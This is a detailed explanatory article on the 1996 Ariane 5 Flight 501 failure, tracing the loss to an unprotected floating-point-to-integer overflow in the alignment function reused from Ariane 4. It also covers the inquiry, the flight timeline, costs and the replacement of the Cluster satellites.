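# Ariane 5 Flight 501 and software reused outside its validated operating envelope

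## The rocket, its inertial units and the software taken from Ariane 4

Ariane 5 Flight 501 was the first launch of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996, from Kourou in French Guiana. The rocket broke up about 39 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, Lübeck and colleagues, 1996), the public report of the official inquiry, traced the loss to software in the two devices that measured the rocket's attitude (the direction it points) and motion. Both devices shut down because of the same error, in which a number was too large for the format the program was converting it to. The software came almost unchanged from the older Ariane 4, where it had never failed in this way, and the part that failed served no purpose after liftoff.

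Software engineers have since used the case as an example of reuse outside the operating envelope, the range of conditions in which a system has been shown to work. Machine learning has a similar problem called distribution shift, where a trained model is used on data that differ from the data its developers built and tested it on. How similar the two problems are depends on details of the rocket, its guidance equipment and its software.

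### Ariane 4 and Ariane 5

The Ariane rockets, which first flew in December 1979, gave Europe its own means of reaching space. Ariane 4 was the family's mainstay from June 1988 to February 2003 and made 113 successful launches, according to the European Space Agency (ESA) page *Ariane 4*. Customers could order it with two, four or no strap-on boosters. Ariane 4 was in the middle of its working life when Ariane 5 first flew, and the two rockets served side by side for years afterwards.

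Ariane 5 was a new design, much larger than Ariane 4. Its main stage had a single engine, the Vulcain, which burned liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen. Two solid-fuel boosters at its sides supplied 90% of the thrust at lift-off, according to Carra, de Dalmau and colleagues in *Europe Ready for Ariane-5 Production*. Before the launch, Julian Moxon reported in the trade magazine *Flight International* that the rocket could carry up to 6.9 tonnes to geostationary transfer orbit, from which communications satellites climb to their final position above the equator. The strongest Ariane 4 could carry 4.6 tonnes there. Moxon also gave a reliability of 98.5% for Ariane 5 and 90% for Ariane 4. The Ariane 5 figure was a design goal, since the rocket had not yet flown, and dated from the early 1980s, when planners wanted a launcher that could carry people. Europe cancelled its crewed spaceplane, Hermes,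 in 1993, but the demand for high reliability stayed in the design, so the rocket carried two of nearly every piece of guidance electronics.

ESA's member states agreed in November 1987 to pay for Ariane 5's development. ESA delegated technical and financial management to CNES, the French space agency, which placed the industrial contracts. Aerospatiale was the industrial architect, responsible for the launcher as a whole system, and the project ran its simulations of complete flights at an Aerospatiale site. Matra Marconi Space, in Toulouse, fitted the guidance electronics into the rocket. Tim Furniss reported in *Flight International* in the weeks after the accident that the inertial units, the devices that failed, came from the French avionics firm Sextant Avionique. Arianespace, which sold and operated Ariane launches, was to take over Ariane 5 after the qualification flights. Carra and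 colleagues counted more than 100 companies and 6,000 people in 12 countries, so a decision about one piece of software could involve several partners, each working under a different contract.

Flight 501, the first of three qualification flights numbered 501 to 503, carried Cluster, four identical ESA satellites that were to fly in a tetrahedron and map small structures in the Earth's magnetic environment in three dimensions. Scientists first proposed the mission in 1982. According to ESA's *Summary* of the mission, Cluster went on an untried rocket because the test flight offered a "free" launch. ESA later had the satellites rebuilt in a recovery programme that it approved at 214 million ECU (the euro's predecessor), and two Russian Soyuz rockets put them into orbit in the summer of 2000.

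### From motion sensor to engine nozzle

Ariane 5 determined its attitude and velocity in flight from measurements made by an on-board inertial unit, which Lions and colleagues call the SRI, after its French name. The unit's laser gyroscopes measured rotation. In a laser gyroscope, two beams of light travel around a closed path in opposite directions. When the device turns, the beams differ in frequency, and the size of the difference gives the rate of turn. Accelerometers measured changes in velocity. The unit that Ariane 5 carried two decades after Flight 501 had a laser gyrometer and three accelerometers, enough for one accelerometer along each axis (Thales, 2018).

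In a gimballed inertial system, the sensors ride on a platform that pivots to keep a constant orientation while the vehicle turns around it. In a strapdown system, the type on Ariane 5, the sensors are fixed rigidly to the vehicle and a computer calculates their orientation. Gimballed systems allow more precise alignment, but they are bigger, more expensive and less reliable, which is why most modern inertial systems are strapdown, according to Inside GNSS's *The Inertialist*.

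The strapdown calculation has a simple core. Call the three accelerometer readings f. They refer to the rocket's own axes, so the computer first uses the gyro data to build a rotation, C, that translates them into fixed directions such as north, east and up. Accelerometers do not register gravity, so the computer adds gravity, g, separately:

dv/dt = C·f + g

Adding up dv/dt over time gives the velocity v, and adding up v over time gives the position. (A real unit also corrects for the rotation of the Earth.) When a rocket is standing on its pad, the accelerometers measure the pad's upward push, about 9.8 metres per second squared. Gravity is the same amount downward, so the sum is zero and the computed velocity stays at zero.

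This works only if C is right at the start. If the computed vertical is off by one degree, about 0.17 metres per second squared of the pad's push appears as sideways acceleration, and after a minute the unit calculates a sideways speed of about 10 metres per second for a rocket that has not moved. Software called the alignment function therefore finds the vertical and north before launch, while the rocket stands still. This function computed the number that overflowed on Flight 501.

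A computer in each inertial unit turns the sensor readings into angles and velocities. It sends these in a data cycle of 72 milliseconds over a databus, a digital line shared by the electronic boxes, to the on-board computer (OBC), which runs the flight program. The program calculates the correction the rocket needs and sends commands to servovalves. These control the flow of hydraulic fluid to actuators, which swivel the engine nozzles. This redirects the thrust and turns the rocket. The gyros measure the turn, and the next set of data reflects it. Moxon gave the Vulcain's range of movement as six degrees in any direction, and Furniss, in a later report on the inquiry, gave the same limit for the booster nozzles.

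This is an ordinary feedback loop, and Lions and colleagues described the flight control system as "of a standard design". Importantly for Flight 501, the on-board computer got attitude data only from the inertial units. If other data arrived in place of attitude data and the flight program did not recognise this, it would calculate a correction from those data and move the nozzles.

### Two identical units, already in service on Ariane 4

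Ariane 5 carried two inertial units with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the on-board computer used its data to steer the rocket. The other was in hot standby, sensing the same motion and running the same program so that it could take over at once. If the on-board computer detected that the active unit had failed, it switched to the standby, provided the standby was still working. The rocket also had two on-board computers, and ESA's *Vehicle equipment bay* page describes all the equipment in the bay housing the guidance electronics as duplicated.

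This kind of duplication protects well against the failure of a single unit, because a worn part or a bad solder joint in one is little evidence of a fault in the other. It protects much less against a design mistake, which both units share.

Lions and colleagues found that the Ariane 5 inertial unit was "practically the same" as one then flying on Ariane 4, "particularly as regards the software". According to Furniss, the Ariane 4 unit had flown on 57 successful launches. To the project in the early 1990s, the unit was probably one of the better-proven parts of an otherwise unproven rocket. But Ariane 5 followed a different path from Ariane 4 in its first seconds of flight and built up horizontal speed much faster.

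### Number formats and exceptions

The error involved how computers store numbers. A computer uses a fixed count of bits (binary digits, each 0 or 1) for each number, and the format determines which numbers fit.

A 16-bit signed integer can hold any of 65,536 whole numbers, from −32,768 to 32,767. The largest physical quantity it can represent depends on the unit the programmers chose. If the integer counts centimetres per second, the maximum is about 328 metres per second, and if it counts metres per second, the maximum is a hundred times higher.

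A 64-bit floating-point number works more like scientific notation. In the usual layout, one bit holds the sign, 52 bits hold the significant digits and 11 bits hold an exponent, which says where the point goes. The format can represent fractions, with about 16 significant decimal digits, and magnitudes up to roughly 10 to the power of 308, far beyond any speed or angle in a rocket. Each number takes four times as much room in memory, or in a message, as a 16-bit integer.

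Programs often calculate in floating point and convert the result to a 16-bit signed integer. For most values this is harmless, because the fraction lost when, for example, 20,000.4 becomes 20,000 rarely matters. But 40,000 is too large for such an integer, and what happens next depends on the processor and the program. Some systems keep only the lowest 16 bits, which turns 40,000 into −25,536 without warning. Others substitute the nearest value that fits, or stop the calculation and signal an error.

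On Ariane 5 the conversion produced an error signal. The programmers had written the inertial unit's software in Ada, a language that the US Department of Defense commissioned for embedded and safety-critical systems. *Exceptions*, a chapter of the 1983 Ada manual, defines an exception as an error or other exceptional situation that arises while a program is running. Raising an exception means abandoning normal execution to draw attention to the situation, and handling it means carrying out some action in response. A programmer can attach a handler to a block of code. A handler for an oversized number might, for instance, substitute the largest value that fits and let the program continue. If the block has no handler, the exception passes outward to the code that called it, and so on up the chain.

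Ada does not guarantee that an exception has a handler. Under the Ada Reference Manual's *Exception Handling* rules, control goes to an applicable handler, "if any". If there is none, the outcome depends on how the designers of the surrounding system decided to treat exceptions in general. For the Ariane inertial units, they had decided to stop the processor.

### The Inquiry Board and its two reports

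Two days after the loss, ESA announced in *Flight 501 failure* (1996) that it and CNES were setting up an independent board, and that early analysis of the flight data pointed towards the launcher's "electrical and software system". The heads of the two agencies, Jean-Marie Luton of ESA and Alain Bensoussan of CNES, named the board's nine members on 10 June. The mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, of the French Académie des Sciences, was chairman, and Lennart Lübeck of the Swedish Space Corporation was vice-chairman. The other members included Gilles Kahn, from the French computer science institute INRIA, and Colin O'Halloran, from the British defence research agency.

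The Board's mandate was to determine the causes of the failure, assess whether the qualification and acceptance tests had been appropriate to the problem, and recommend corrections. In *Measures taken after 1st Ariane-5 test flight* (1996), ESA promised the Board access to all the industrial teams, documents and hardware it needed. The Board started work on 13 June and dated its report 19 July. ESA and CNES presented the findings on 23 July and promised in ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) to act on all the recommendations.

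The Board had some ties to the programme. One member came from Daimler Benz Aerospace, which built the upper stage and the Vulcain's combustion chamber. A committee of five technical advisers assisted the Board, including one each from ESA, CNES, Aerospatiale and Matra Marconi Space. These ties probably help explain how the Board could work so fast. They do not seem to have softened its report. Lions and colleagues concluded that the programme's "extensive reviews and tests" had not included adequate analysis and testing of the inertial unit, a criticism that applied to the organisations that had supplied the advisers.

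Lions and colleagues said they concentrated on the causes of the failure, the systems under suspicion and anything similar or connected, and limited their recommendations to those areas. They consulted the telemetry, the measurements that the rocket radioed to the ground, but did not evaluate it themselves. They also did not review the whole launcher. They based their findings on presentations by the project teams and on the project's documents.

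The Board wrote two reports. The public one is short and written for a general technical reader. It includes none of the software code and does not give the value that overflowed. The second, for restricted circulation, gives the findings in more technical detail, including the results of the Board's examination of the code.

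## The flight of 4 June 1996, from ignition to break-up

### From the countdown to 36 seconds

Poor visibility delayed the launch by almost an hour. The launch window opened at 08:35 local time, but the sky was not yet clear enough to meet the launch rules, so controllers stopped the countdown seven minutes before H0, the time of the main engine ignition command. Furniss reported that they were waiting for rain clouds to clear over a tracking-camera site on Devil's Island, and that the pictures of the flight were still unclear. Lions and colleagues found that neither the weather nor anything in the countdown contributed to the failure.

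H0 was at 09:33:59 in Kourou, or 12:33:59 Universal Time. The Vulcain engine started and ran for 7.5 seconds while the rocket stood on the pad. Then the two solid boosters ignited, and the 52-metre, 730-tonne rocket lifted off.

The rocket flew almost as planned for the next half-minute. According to de Dalmau and Gigou's *Ariane-5*, it accelerated off the pad at 4.4 metres per second squared instead of the expected 5.3. Thirty seconds into the flight it was 100 metres lower than planned and flying at Mach 0.53 (53% of the speed of sound) instead of 0.56. Both figures were within specification. The guidance function switched on at 25.7 seconds, when the rocket reached a set velocity, and the flight control system allowed for the shortfall correctly. Since the rocket was slightly slower than planned, the overflow in the inertial units probably did not need an unusual flight to set it off.

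### The last two seconds

At 36.7 seconds the computer in the backup inertial unit stopped because a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity had overflowed. About 0.05 seconds later the active unit stopped for the same reason. The on-board computer could not switch to the backup because it had already stopped. The active unit was now sending mainly diagnostic data about its own failure, and the on-board computer used this as flight data.

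The result looked like a large error in the rocket's attitude, so the on-board computer commanded a large correction even though the rocket was pointing the right way. The booster nozzles swung to their limit, and the Vulcain engine's nozzle followed slightly later.

The rocket turned sharply, until its angle of attack (the angle between its long axis and the oncoming air) was more than 20 degrees. It was flying at 857 kilometres per hour. At that speed and height, air pushes on a surface facing it with a force of roughly two and a half tonnes per square metre, and a launcher is built to meet this air nose-first. According to Moxon, the fairing (the shell around the satellites) broke up first, then the boosters separated and the whole structure collapsed. The boosters tore their electrical links to the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system as designed.

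The timeline below combines times from Lions and colleagues, ESA, and de Dalmau and Gigou. Times after lift-off are based on an assumed lift-off at H0 plus 7.5 seconds.

| Time from H0 | Time from lift-off | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7 min | | Controllers hold the countdown for visibility |
| −3 s | −10.5 s | Inertial units enter flight mode |
| 0 | −7.5 s | Vulcain ignition command, 12:33:59 UT |
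| 7.5 s | 0 | Boosters ignite and the rocket lifts off |
| 22 s | 14.5 s | Pressure variations begin in the Vulcain's nozzle actuators |
| 25.7 s | 18.2 s | Guidance function starts |
| 36.7 s | 29.2 s | Backup inertial unit stops |
| about 36.75 s | about 29.25 s | Active inertial unit stops |
| from about 37 s | from about 29.5 s | Booster nozzles swing to their limit, then the Vulcain's |
| about 39 s | about 31.5 s | Rocket breaks up and self-destructs |
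| 42 s | 34.5 s | Ground stations receive the last telemetry |

Early reports differed on whether ground controllers or the on-board system destroyed the rocket. On the day, Wilkie (1996) reported in *Bang! went $7bn research, pounds 500m in kit, 10 years' work* that ground controllers had detonated the remains to protect a residential area. Furniss wrote that the control centre sent a duplicate of the on-board destruct command. Lions and colleagues described the destruction as automatic. These accounts are compatible if the on-board system acted first and the controllers sent their command as a precaution.

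About 100 guests who had watched from two miles away left the area in gas masks. The solid boosters' exhaust contains hydrochloric acid, and more than 100 sensors were in place to track it. De Dalmau and Gigou reported that the acid fell within 500 metres of the pad and that no instrument detected gas at ground level outside the launch area. The cloud drifted out to sea.

### Times and altitudes that seem to disagree

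Many discrepancies between accounts of the flight come from the 7.5 seconds between H0 and lift-off. Lions and colleagues put the loss of guidance at 37 seconds after ignition began, or 30 seconds after lift-off. Furniss put the break-up at 31.5 seconds after lift-off, which is 39 seconds after H0. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, mistakenly wrote that the rocket began to disintegrate 39 seconds after lift-off. Moxon gave lift-off as 6 seconds after ignition, but ESA's figure of 7.5 seconds is probably right, since it reconciles Furniss's time with the Board's.

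Published accounts give the interval between the two shutdowns as 72, 50, 20 or zero milliseconds. Lions and colleagues wrote that the backup had stopped "during the previous data cycle", and separately that the gap was about 0.05 seconds. These statements are compatible, because a data cycle lasts 72 milliseconds and two events 50 milliseconds apart can fall in neighbouring cycles. Le Lann mistook the length of the cycle for the gap and wrote that the backup had stopped 72 milliseconds earlier. Nothing in the Board's report supports Moxon's figure of 20 milliseconds, and ESA's summary of the findings rounds the gap to zero with the word "simultaneous".

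The order of the shutdowns made little difference. If the active unit had stopped first, the on-board computer could have switched to the backup, but the backup would have stopped a twentieth of a second later.

The reported altitudes also fit a single climb. ESA gave 3,500 metres at 37 seconds. Lions and colleagues gave about 3,700 metres for the point where the rocket veered off and broke up, and about 4,000 metres for the self-destruction. At 857 kilometres per hour, the rocket was covering about 240 metres every second, mostly upwards. Two seconds at that speed add nearly 500 metres to ESA's figure, bringing it to about 4,000 metres.

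### How the investigators established the sequence

Ground stations received telemetry until H0 plus 42 seconds, about three seconds after the break-up began. CNES in Toulouse plotted each measurement against time, and Aerospatiale analysed the electrical data. Investigators also had radar tracks, films and infrared images. Within days, this evidence pointed to the inertial units, since both had stopped at almost the same moment and the nozzles had moved immediately afterwards.

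However, engineers had designed the telemetry to transmit failure details from only one inertial unit, whichever failed first, and the backup failed first. To get those details for the active unit, whose data had steered the rocket in its last two seconds, investigators needed the hardware itself.

The debris fell on about 12 square kilometres of mangrove swamp and savanna east of the pad. Flight safety staff calculated its expected landing area from the rocket's last position, its velocity and the wind at each altitude. Search teams then photographed the area and recorded the position of each item by GPS. De Dalmau and Gigou counted almost 100 people in the recovery, including firemen, security guards and legionnaires, who worked for several weeks with helicopters and amphibious vehicles. They looked first for the inertial units and the on-board computers. By 14 June, ESA had announced that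 investigators had inspected much of the equipment bay and found a malfunction in the inertial platforms.

The inertial units recorded failures in EEPROM, a type of memory that keeps its contents without power. Investigators read this memory in the recovered units and found the precise circumstances in which each had stopped. The Board examined the source code and found it consistent with this explanation. Engineers then ran the inertial unit's software on a computer, using a simulated environment and Flight 501's actual trajectory, and reproduced the failure of both units.

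Lions and colleagues concluded that the chain of events was established "beyond reasonable doubt". This seems justified, because each kind of evidence covers a weakness in another. The memory readouts identified the error, but a damaged or overheated unit might also have recorded one. The simulation showed that the error could occur without damage, since the software failed in the same way on an ordinary computer given only the flight's trajectory. The simulation covered only the inertial units. The evidence for the later steps, from the diagnostic data to the break-up, is the telemetry, which recorded both booster nozzles swinging to their limit, together with the radar tracks and the films.

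### The pressure variations in the nozzle actuators

The telemetry also contained several anomalies that the Board set aside. Most were minor. The main exception was in the hydraulic pressure of the Vulcain's nozzle actuators, which began to vary about ten times a second at about 22 seconds, with the variations growing over time. An investigator might reasonably have suspected this fault, since it affected the steering of the main engine and appeared 15 seconds before the steering failed.

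Lions and colleagues called the hydraulic pressure variations significant and not yet fully explained, but judged that they had no bearing on the loss. Their public report gives no detailed argument for this, but the rest of their evidence explains the sequence of events without the variations. The inertial units stopped in the simulation without any hydraulic disturbance, and the nozzles swung to their limit because of a command.

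De Dalmau and Gigou later gave the likely cause as buffeting, in which the airflow around the rear of the rocket shook its structure and affected the actuators. Further tests confirmed the effect and indicated that it would not grow out of control.

In autumn 1997, Furniss reported that data from Flight 501 indicated the Vulcain had swivelled more than engineers had predicted, which used up more of the actuators' oil. In simulations, the oil could run out before the end of the engine's planned 580-second burn. ESA delayed the second flight to study this. Furniss did not mention buffeting, but the two reports probably concern the same behaviour or closely connected parts of it. If so, the anomaly that had nothing to do with the loss of Flight 501 might have threatened a longer flight.

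### What the loss cost

Published estimates of the cost range from about $370 million to about $800 million, largely because they measure different things. The rocket and the satellites were uninsured.

Two of the best-known figures for the loss are about $370 million and $500 million. Le Lann gave about 1.9 billion French francs, or $370 million, and a delay of one year. Moxon gave $366 million. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Put it in the contract*, wrote of a "$500-million software error", a figure that has persisted in software engineering. But Aviation Week's *Ariane 5 Explosion Dooms Science Mission* used the same sum for the Cluster project, and Garlington (1996), in *Ariane 5 failure*, quoted the *Financial Times* as valuing the four satellites alone at that amount.

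Estimates that include the rocket are higher. Wilkie put the rocket and payload at around £500 million, or about $760 million at the exchange rate implied elsewhere in his article. The matching number in pounds may have added to the confusion. *The Ariane 5 explosion*, a web page about the mathematics of the faulty conversion, gives 1,200 million Deutschmarks, or about $800 million at 1996 rates.

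The lower figure is harder to interpret, since $370 million is less than the satellites alone were supposedly worth. BTW Media reports that ESA later estimated the financial impact at 288 million ECU up to the completion of Ariane 5's qualification, which is about $366 million, or 1.9 billion francs, at 1996 exchange rates. The match in both currencies suggests that Le Lann, Moxon and ESA were all giving the same estimate, and that it measured the extra cost to the Ariane 5 programme rather than the value of what exploded. This explanation is probable but not certain, because it depends on a second-hand report of ESA's figure. The $500 million is best read as the approximate price of the satellites.

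### The four Cluster satellites and their replacements

Search teams recovered most parts of the four satellites from the swamp and sent them to ESA's technical centre in the Netherlands, but none could fly again. The day after the launch, ESA's science director, Roger Bonnet, met the scientists in charge of the instruments and promised to support a recovery of the mission. The engineers were still in Kourou and began planning it there.

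The mission's builders had made five units of each of the 11 instruments, one as a reserve, according to the Max Planck Institute for Solar System Research's *The Aborted Launch of Cluster I*. The reserve instruments and a spare satellite structure were enough to build a fifth satellite, which ESA named Phoenix. Credland and Schmidt wrote in *The Resurrection of the Cluster Scientific Mission* that the proposal divided the scientists. A single satellite could not do the work of four, and some feared that governments would treat Phoenix as sufficient compensation for the loss. ESA went ahead anyway, partly to keep the scientific and industrial teams together.

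In July 1996 ESA's Science Programme Committee, made up of delegates from the member states, considered the costs of three options. Phoenix would cost 30 million accounting units (ESA's equivalent of the ECU), provided its launch was free. Rebuilding all four satellites to the old design would cost 351 million, and a new design about 640 million. The committee would get no new money for any of these, so other science missions would have to wait. In November an advisory committee proposed a limit of 210 million.

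The hardest part was paying for the instruments, which national agencies funded. Several member states said in early 1997 that they could not afford their share, and ESA eventually offered to cover about 40% of the instrument costs. The launch was also a problem because places on Ariane rockets were becoming scarce, and Arianespace itself suggested the Russian Soyuz.

Credland and Schmidt dated the final approval to 3 April 1997, although ESA's *Cluster will fly again!* (1997) had announced an agreement on 26 March. The replacement mission, Cluster II, consisted of Phoenix and three new satellites, which followed the original design as closely as possible to save on development and testing. Moxon put the mission's cost at $248 million and the price of each Soyuz launch at $69 million, whereas the original four satellites had been launched free of charge.

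## The alignment function that kept running after lift-off

The alignment function, which computed the number that overflowed, had no purpose after lift-off. Lions and colleagues found that it kept running in flight because of a feature engineers had added for the countdowns of earlier Ariane rockets.

### Finding up and north on the pad

On the pad, the inertial unit finds the vertical by comparing how much of the pad's upward push each of its three accelerometers measures. North is harder to find. The gyroscopes measure the Earth's rotation, which is 15 degrees an hour. At Kourou, about five degrees from the equator, the Earth's axis is almost parallel to the ground, so the direction of the measured rotation gives north. None of the rotation is around the true east-west line. If the unit's estimate of east is off by a tenth of a degree, it measures a rotation of 0.026 degrees an hour around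 the estimated line. The unit has to average its readings for a long time to detect a rotation this slow, which is probably much of the reason a normal alignment took 45 minutes or more.

The sensors also have errors of their own. An accelerometer may read slightly above zero when it should read zero, and a gyroscope may register a slow turn that is not happening. The alignment function estimates these offsets too, which it can do only because the rocket is standing still at a known position. In simplified form:

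reading = value expected at rest + real motion + sensor offset

The rocket is stationary on the pad, so the software knows what the sensors should read. It subtracts those expected readings from the actual ones, and any difference must come from a sensor offset or an error in the estimated directions of up and north.

In flight the rocket is moving, but the software makes the same subtraction and so counts that movement as sensor error. A sideways acceleration of 1 metre per second squared looks like an accelerometer offset of that size, or like an error of almost six degrees in the estimated vertical. A rocket tilting over at one degree per second is turning 240 times as fast as the Earth, and the software counts that rotation as gyroscope error. Lions and colleagues described the function as "totally disrupted" in flight.

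The alignment function also calculates the horizontal bias, BH, as an indicator of alignment precision over time. BH is related to the horizontal velocity that the unit senses. A rocket on the pad has no horizontal velocity, so a growing BH there would presumably be a sign of poor alignment. In flight, BH grows because the rocket is moving.

The alignment function's wrong results probably never reached the steering. Ariane 4 rockets flew with the function running and stayed on course, and de Dalmau and Gigou reported normal flight control on Flight 501 until the inertial units failed. But the function shared a computer with calculations the rocket still needed, so an error in alignment could stop both.

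### The 50-second window and Flight 33

On Ariane 4, the inertial unit entered flight mode nine seconds before H0. Five seconds before H0, the launcher began operations that took several hours to reset. If the countdown stopped between these two moments, the rest of the rocket could be ready again fairly soon, but the inertial unit would need a new alignment, and a short launch window might close before that finished.

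Engineers therefore kept the alignment function running for 50 seconds after flight mode began. According to Lions and colleagues, they chose this figure because the ground equipment needed that long to regain full control of the launcher after a hold. The rocket would still be on the pad with a valid alignment, so the countdown could restart without the 45-minute wait. The requirement was more than ten years old when the Board reported in July 1996, so it predates Ariane 4's first flight.

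The alignment function ran for a fixed 50 seconds from the start of flight mode, whether or not there was a hold, instead of stopping at lift-off. On a normal Ariane 4 launch it ended 41 seconds after H0, when the rocket was already in the air and the function was no longer needed.

Lions and colleagues described a hold in these few seconds as "rather unlikely", and found that launch teams had used the feature once, on Flight 33 in 1989. This was the Ariane 4 launch of 8 August that carried the star-mapping satellite Hipparcos. ESA's *Hipparcos Launch* (1997), which describes a video of the event, lists a final countdown in which the "cryogenic arms fail to open", then another final countdown and take-off. These arms connect the launch tower to the rocket's tanks of very cold propellant, and have to swing clear before it leaves. The description does not mention the inertial unit, but the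 failure came so late in the countdown that it probably caused the hold the Board had in mind.

### Why Ariane 5 did not need it

Lions and colleagues concluded that the requirement did not apply to Ariane 5, which had a different preparation sequence. Their public report does not describe that sequence, but the timing of the countdown suggests why the requirement did not apply. The inertial units entered flight mode three seconds before H0. De Dalmau and Gigou wrote that, before the changes that followed the accident, an automatic hold was possible only until three seconds before H0. If both times refer to the same countdown, it could not stop automatically once flight mode had begun, so the feature had no late hold to handle.

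The 50-second window nevertheless stayed in the software. On Ariane 5 it opened at H0 minus 3 seconds and was due to close at H0 plus 47. Lift-off came at H0 plus 7.5, so alignment was due to run for 39.5 seconds in flight, which the Board gave as "approx. 40 seconds". The overflow came at H0 plus 36.7, about 10 seconds before the window was due to close.

A 39-second window would have closed just before the overflow. Opening the 50-second window nine seconds before H0, as on Ariane 4, would not have been enough, because it would have closed 41 seconds after H0, more than four seconds after the overflow.

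Lions and colleagues wrote that the project kept the function "for commonality reasons", so that Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 could use the same software. They presumed the reasoning was that engineers should not change software that worked well on Ariane 4 unless the change was proven necessary. FlightGlobal's *What went wrong* attributes Flight 501's use of Ariane 4 inertial units to cost. The two explanations are compatible, because separate software for Ariane 5 would have given the partners a second version to test and maintain.

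### Dead, deactivated and unneeded code

Accounts of Flight 501 often call the alignment software "dead code", a term with a precise meaning in DO-178C, the standard that aviation authorities use when they approve software for civil aircraft. DO-178C came out more than a decade after the flight and covers aircraft rather than rockets, so it did not apply to the project. But its definitions help to distinguish several ideas that are often conflated under the term.

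Under DO-178C, dead code is code that a development error has left in the program and that cannot run, according to *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), a guide to the standard's revision. In an example from Keaton's *Proposed revision of "6.26 Dead and Deactivated Code"* (2010), a program sets a variable to zero and then immediately checks whether it is zero, so the instructions for a nonzero value can never run.

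Deactivated code is included in software on purpose. The definition Keaton quoted, from the version of the standard before DO-178C, covers code that the designers do not intend to run, such as an unused part of an older component, and code that runs only in certain configurations, such as when a hardware pin enables it. DO-178C requires designers to build in a mechanism that prevents such code from running by accident.

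Neither definition fits the alignment function after lift-off, because the designers intended it to run then and it did. The most accurate description is "unneeded code", which is not a DO-178C term.

| | Does it run in service? | Why is it in the program? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead code | Never | A development error | Instructions for a condition that cannot occur |
| Deactivated code | Never, or only in some configurations | The designers chose to include it | A feature that a hardware pin enables |
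| Unneeded code | Yes | Its purpose has ended or does not apply | The alignment function after lift-off |

DO-178C also has a wider category, extraneous code, which covers any code that results from an error, whether or not it can run. This comes closer, but the alignment function had a requirement behind it. The project had kept that requirement for Ariane 5, so a reviewer who traced the code back to its requirements would have found one. The mistake was in the requirement. (Le Lann made a related argument, that the specification lacked a requirement for when alignment should stop.)

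NASA's *Dead / Dormant Code and Safety Critical Software* uses a looser definition of dead code, which includes code that runs but whose result is never used. The alignment function in flight fits that definition.

The choice of term matters because a search for dead code would probably have missed this function. Engineers can use coverage testing, which records the parts of a program that run during tests, to find code that never runs. The alignment function ran before every launch, so a coverage test would have counted it as used. AdaCore, which makes Ada programming tools, says in its guide *Detecting Unreachable Code and Dead Code* that code that runs without its result being used is much harder to find. A search for that kind of code would probably have missed the alignment function too, because the inertial unit needed its results on the pad, though not after lift-off.

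### Whether to leave working software alone

The case for leaving the function in place is stronger than it looks in hindsight. Any change to flight software can introduce an error and requires retesting. Removing code can also break something that depends on it, and NASA's page on dead and dormant code advises developers to check for dependencies before they remove anything, especially in software that several projects share. A modified version would also have lacked the Ariane 4 software's record of dozens of successful launches.

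The feature had rescued a countdown on Ariane 4 but had no benefit on Ariane 5. The only good reason to keep it on Ariane 5 was that changing the software might be riskier than leaving it alone. NASA's *Dead Code Exclusion*, part of the agency's software engineering handbook, describes how to compare those risks. A project identifies the inherited functions it does not need, weighs the risk of leaving each one in place against the risk of removing it, and justifies in writing any that it keeps. The comparison should focus on technical risk to the mission, not cost. The handbook also notes that unneeded inherited functions tend to go untested, because missions usually test only what their own requirements call for.

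There is little sign that the Ariane 5 project made this comparison. Lions and colleagues found that the reviews had not fully analysed the limitations of the alignment software, and that the reviewers had not realised what might happen if it kept running in flight. The project was reasonably cautious about changing software, but it seems not to have examined the risk of leaving this software unchanged.

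The Board recommended switching off the alignment function immediately after lift-off. It added a general rule that "no software function should run during flight unless it is needed". The meaning of "needed" is open to argument, since a backup inertial unit contributes nothing on most flights, but no one would switch it off. A sensible reading is that a function is needed for as long as the event it guards against can still happen. The realignment feature guarded against a late countdown hold, which cannot happen after lift-off.

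On this reading, the Board's rule and the commonality argument conflict less than they seem to. Both rockets could have used the same program with alignment stopping at lift-off, and Ariane 4 would have lost no protection. Alternatively, a setting in the shared program could have disabled alignment after lift-off on Ariane 5, making that feature deactivated code in the sense of DO-178C. Either option would have needed some new code and tests, and the first would also have needed a reliable lift-off signal. That seems a modest amount of work to stop a function that could no longer do anything useful.

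For the second flight, engineers adopted the Board's recommendation to stop the alignment function at lift-off. They also changed the countdown to allow an automatic hold until seven seconds after H0, in case a fault appeared while the Vulcain was starting. As on Ariane 4, there was now a short period after the start of flight mode when a hold could occur. An alignment function that stops at lift-off still covers that period. On Flight 501, it would have stopped 29 seconds before the overflow.

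## The number conversion and the decision to leave it unprotected

The alignment function failed while converting the horizontal bias, BH, from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer. Engineers had already searched the software for conversions like this that could overflow, found seven variables at risk and protected four. They left BH and two others unprotected, for reasons that probably looked sound at the time.

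### From a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer

The inertial unit's computer calculated BH as a 64-bit number, which had far more range than BH could ever need. Lions and colleagues did not say why the software needed a 16-bit copy. Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, thought the copy was probably for other equipment, because airborne software often converts its results for a databus that carries 16 bits at a time. Garlington wrote flight control software for military aircraft but had not seen the Ariane code. Colin O'Halloran, the British member of the Inquiry Board, had read it, and in Welcome to the Jungle's *The Ariane 5 Failure* (2020) he also described the software sending a value over a 16-bit bus.

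Berry (1996), a French computer scientist, gave a different explanation in *Logiciels*, a talk to a management seminar in Paris. He thought the software saved the number in permanent memory so that the unit could resume after a countdown hold. He was relying on the Board's published report, and he gave the original format as 32 bits where the Board gives 64, so O'Halloran is the better source on this point.

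Programmers rarely convert such a value directly. If BH ran from 0 to 25, a direct conversion would leave only 26 possible results and lose all the detail between them. The program therefore multiplies the value by a scale factor first, which spreads the expected values over the whole integer range. Garlington wrote an example in Ada, with invented numbers, in which BH can lie anywhere between −25 and 25:

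integer = BH × 1,310.7 − 0.5, rounded to a whole number

The factor is 65,535 (the distance from the lowest 16-bit integer to the highest) divided by 50 (the distance from −25 to 25). The subtraction is needed because the integer range has one more negative number than positive. In the example, the highest BH on Ariane 4 is 20, which becomes 26,214. A BH of 25 becomes 32,767, the largest integer that fits. A BH of 30 would have to become about 39,321, so the conversion fails even though 30 is a small number.

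Widening the range reduces precision. In Garlington's example, one integer step represents about 0.0008 units of BH, and doubling the permitted range would also double the step. The scale sets the largest value the software will accept, so whoever chooses it needs to know what the vehicle can do. The Board did not publish the real scale or the units of BH, so its public report does not show how fast the rocket was moving horizontally when the value became too large for the integer.

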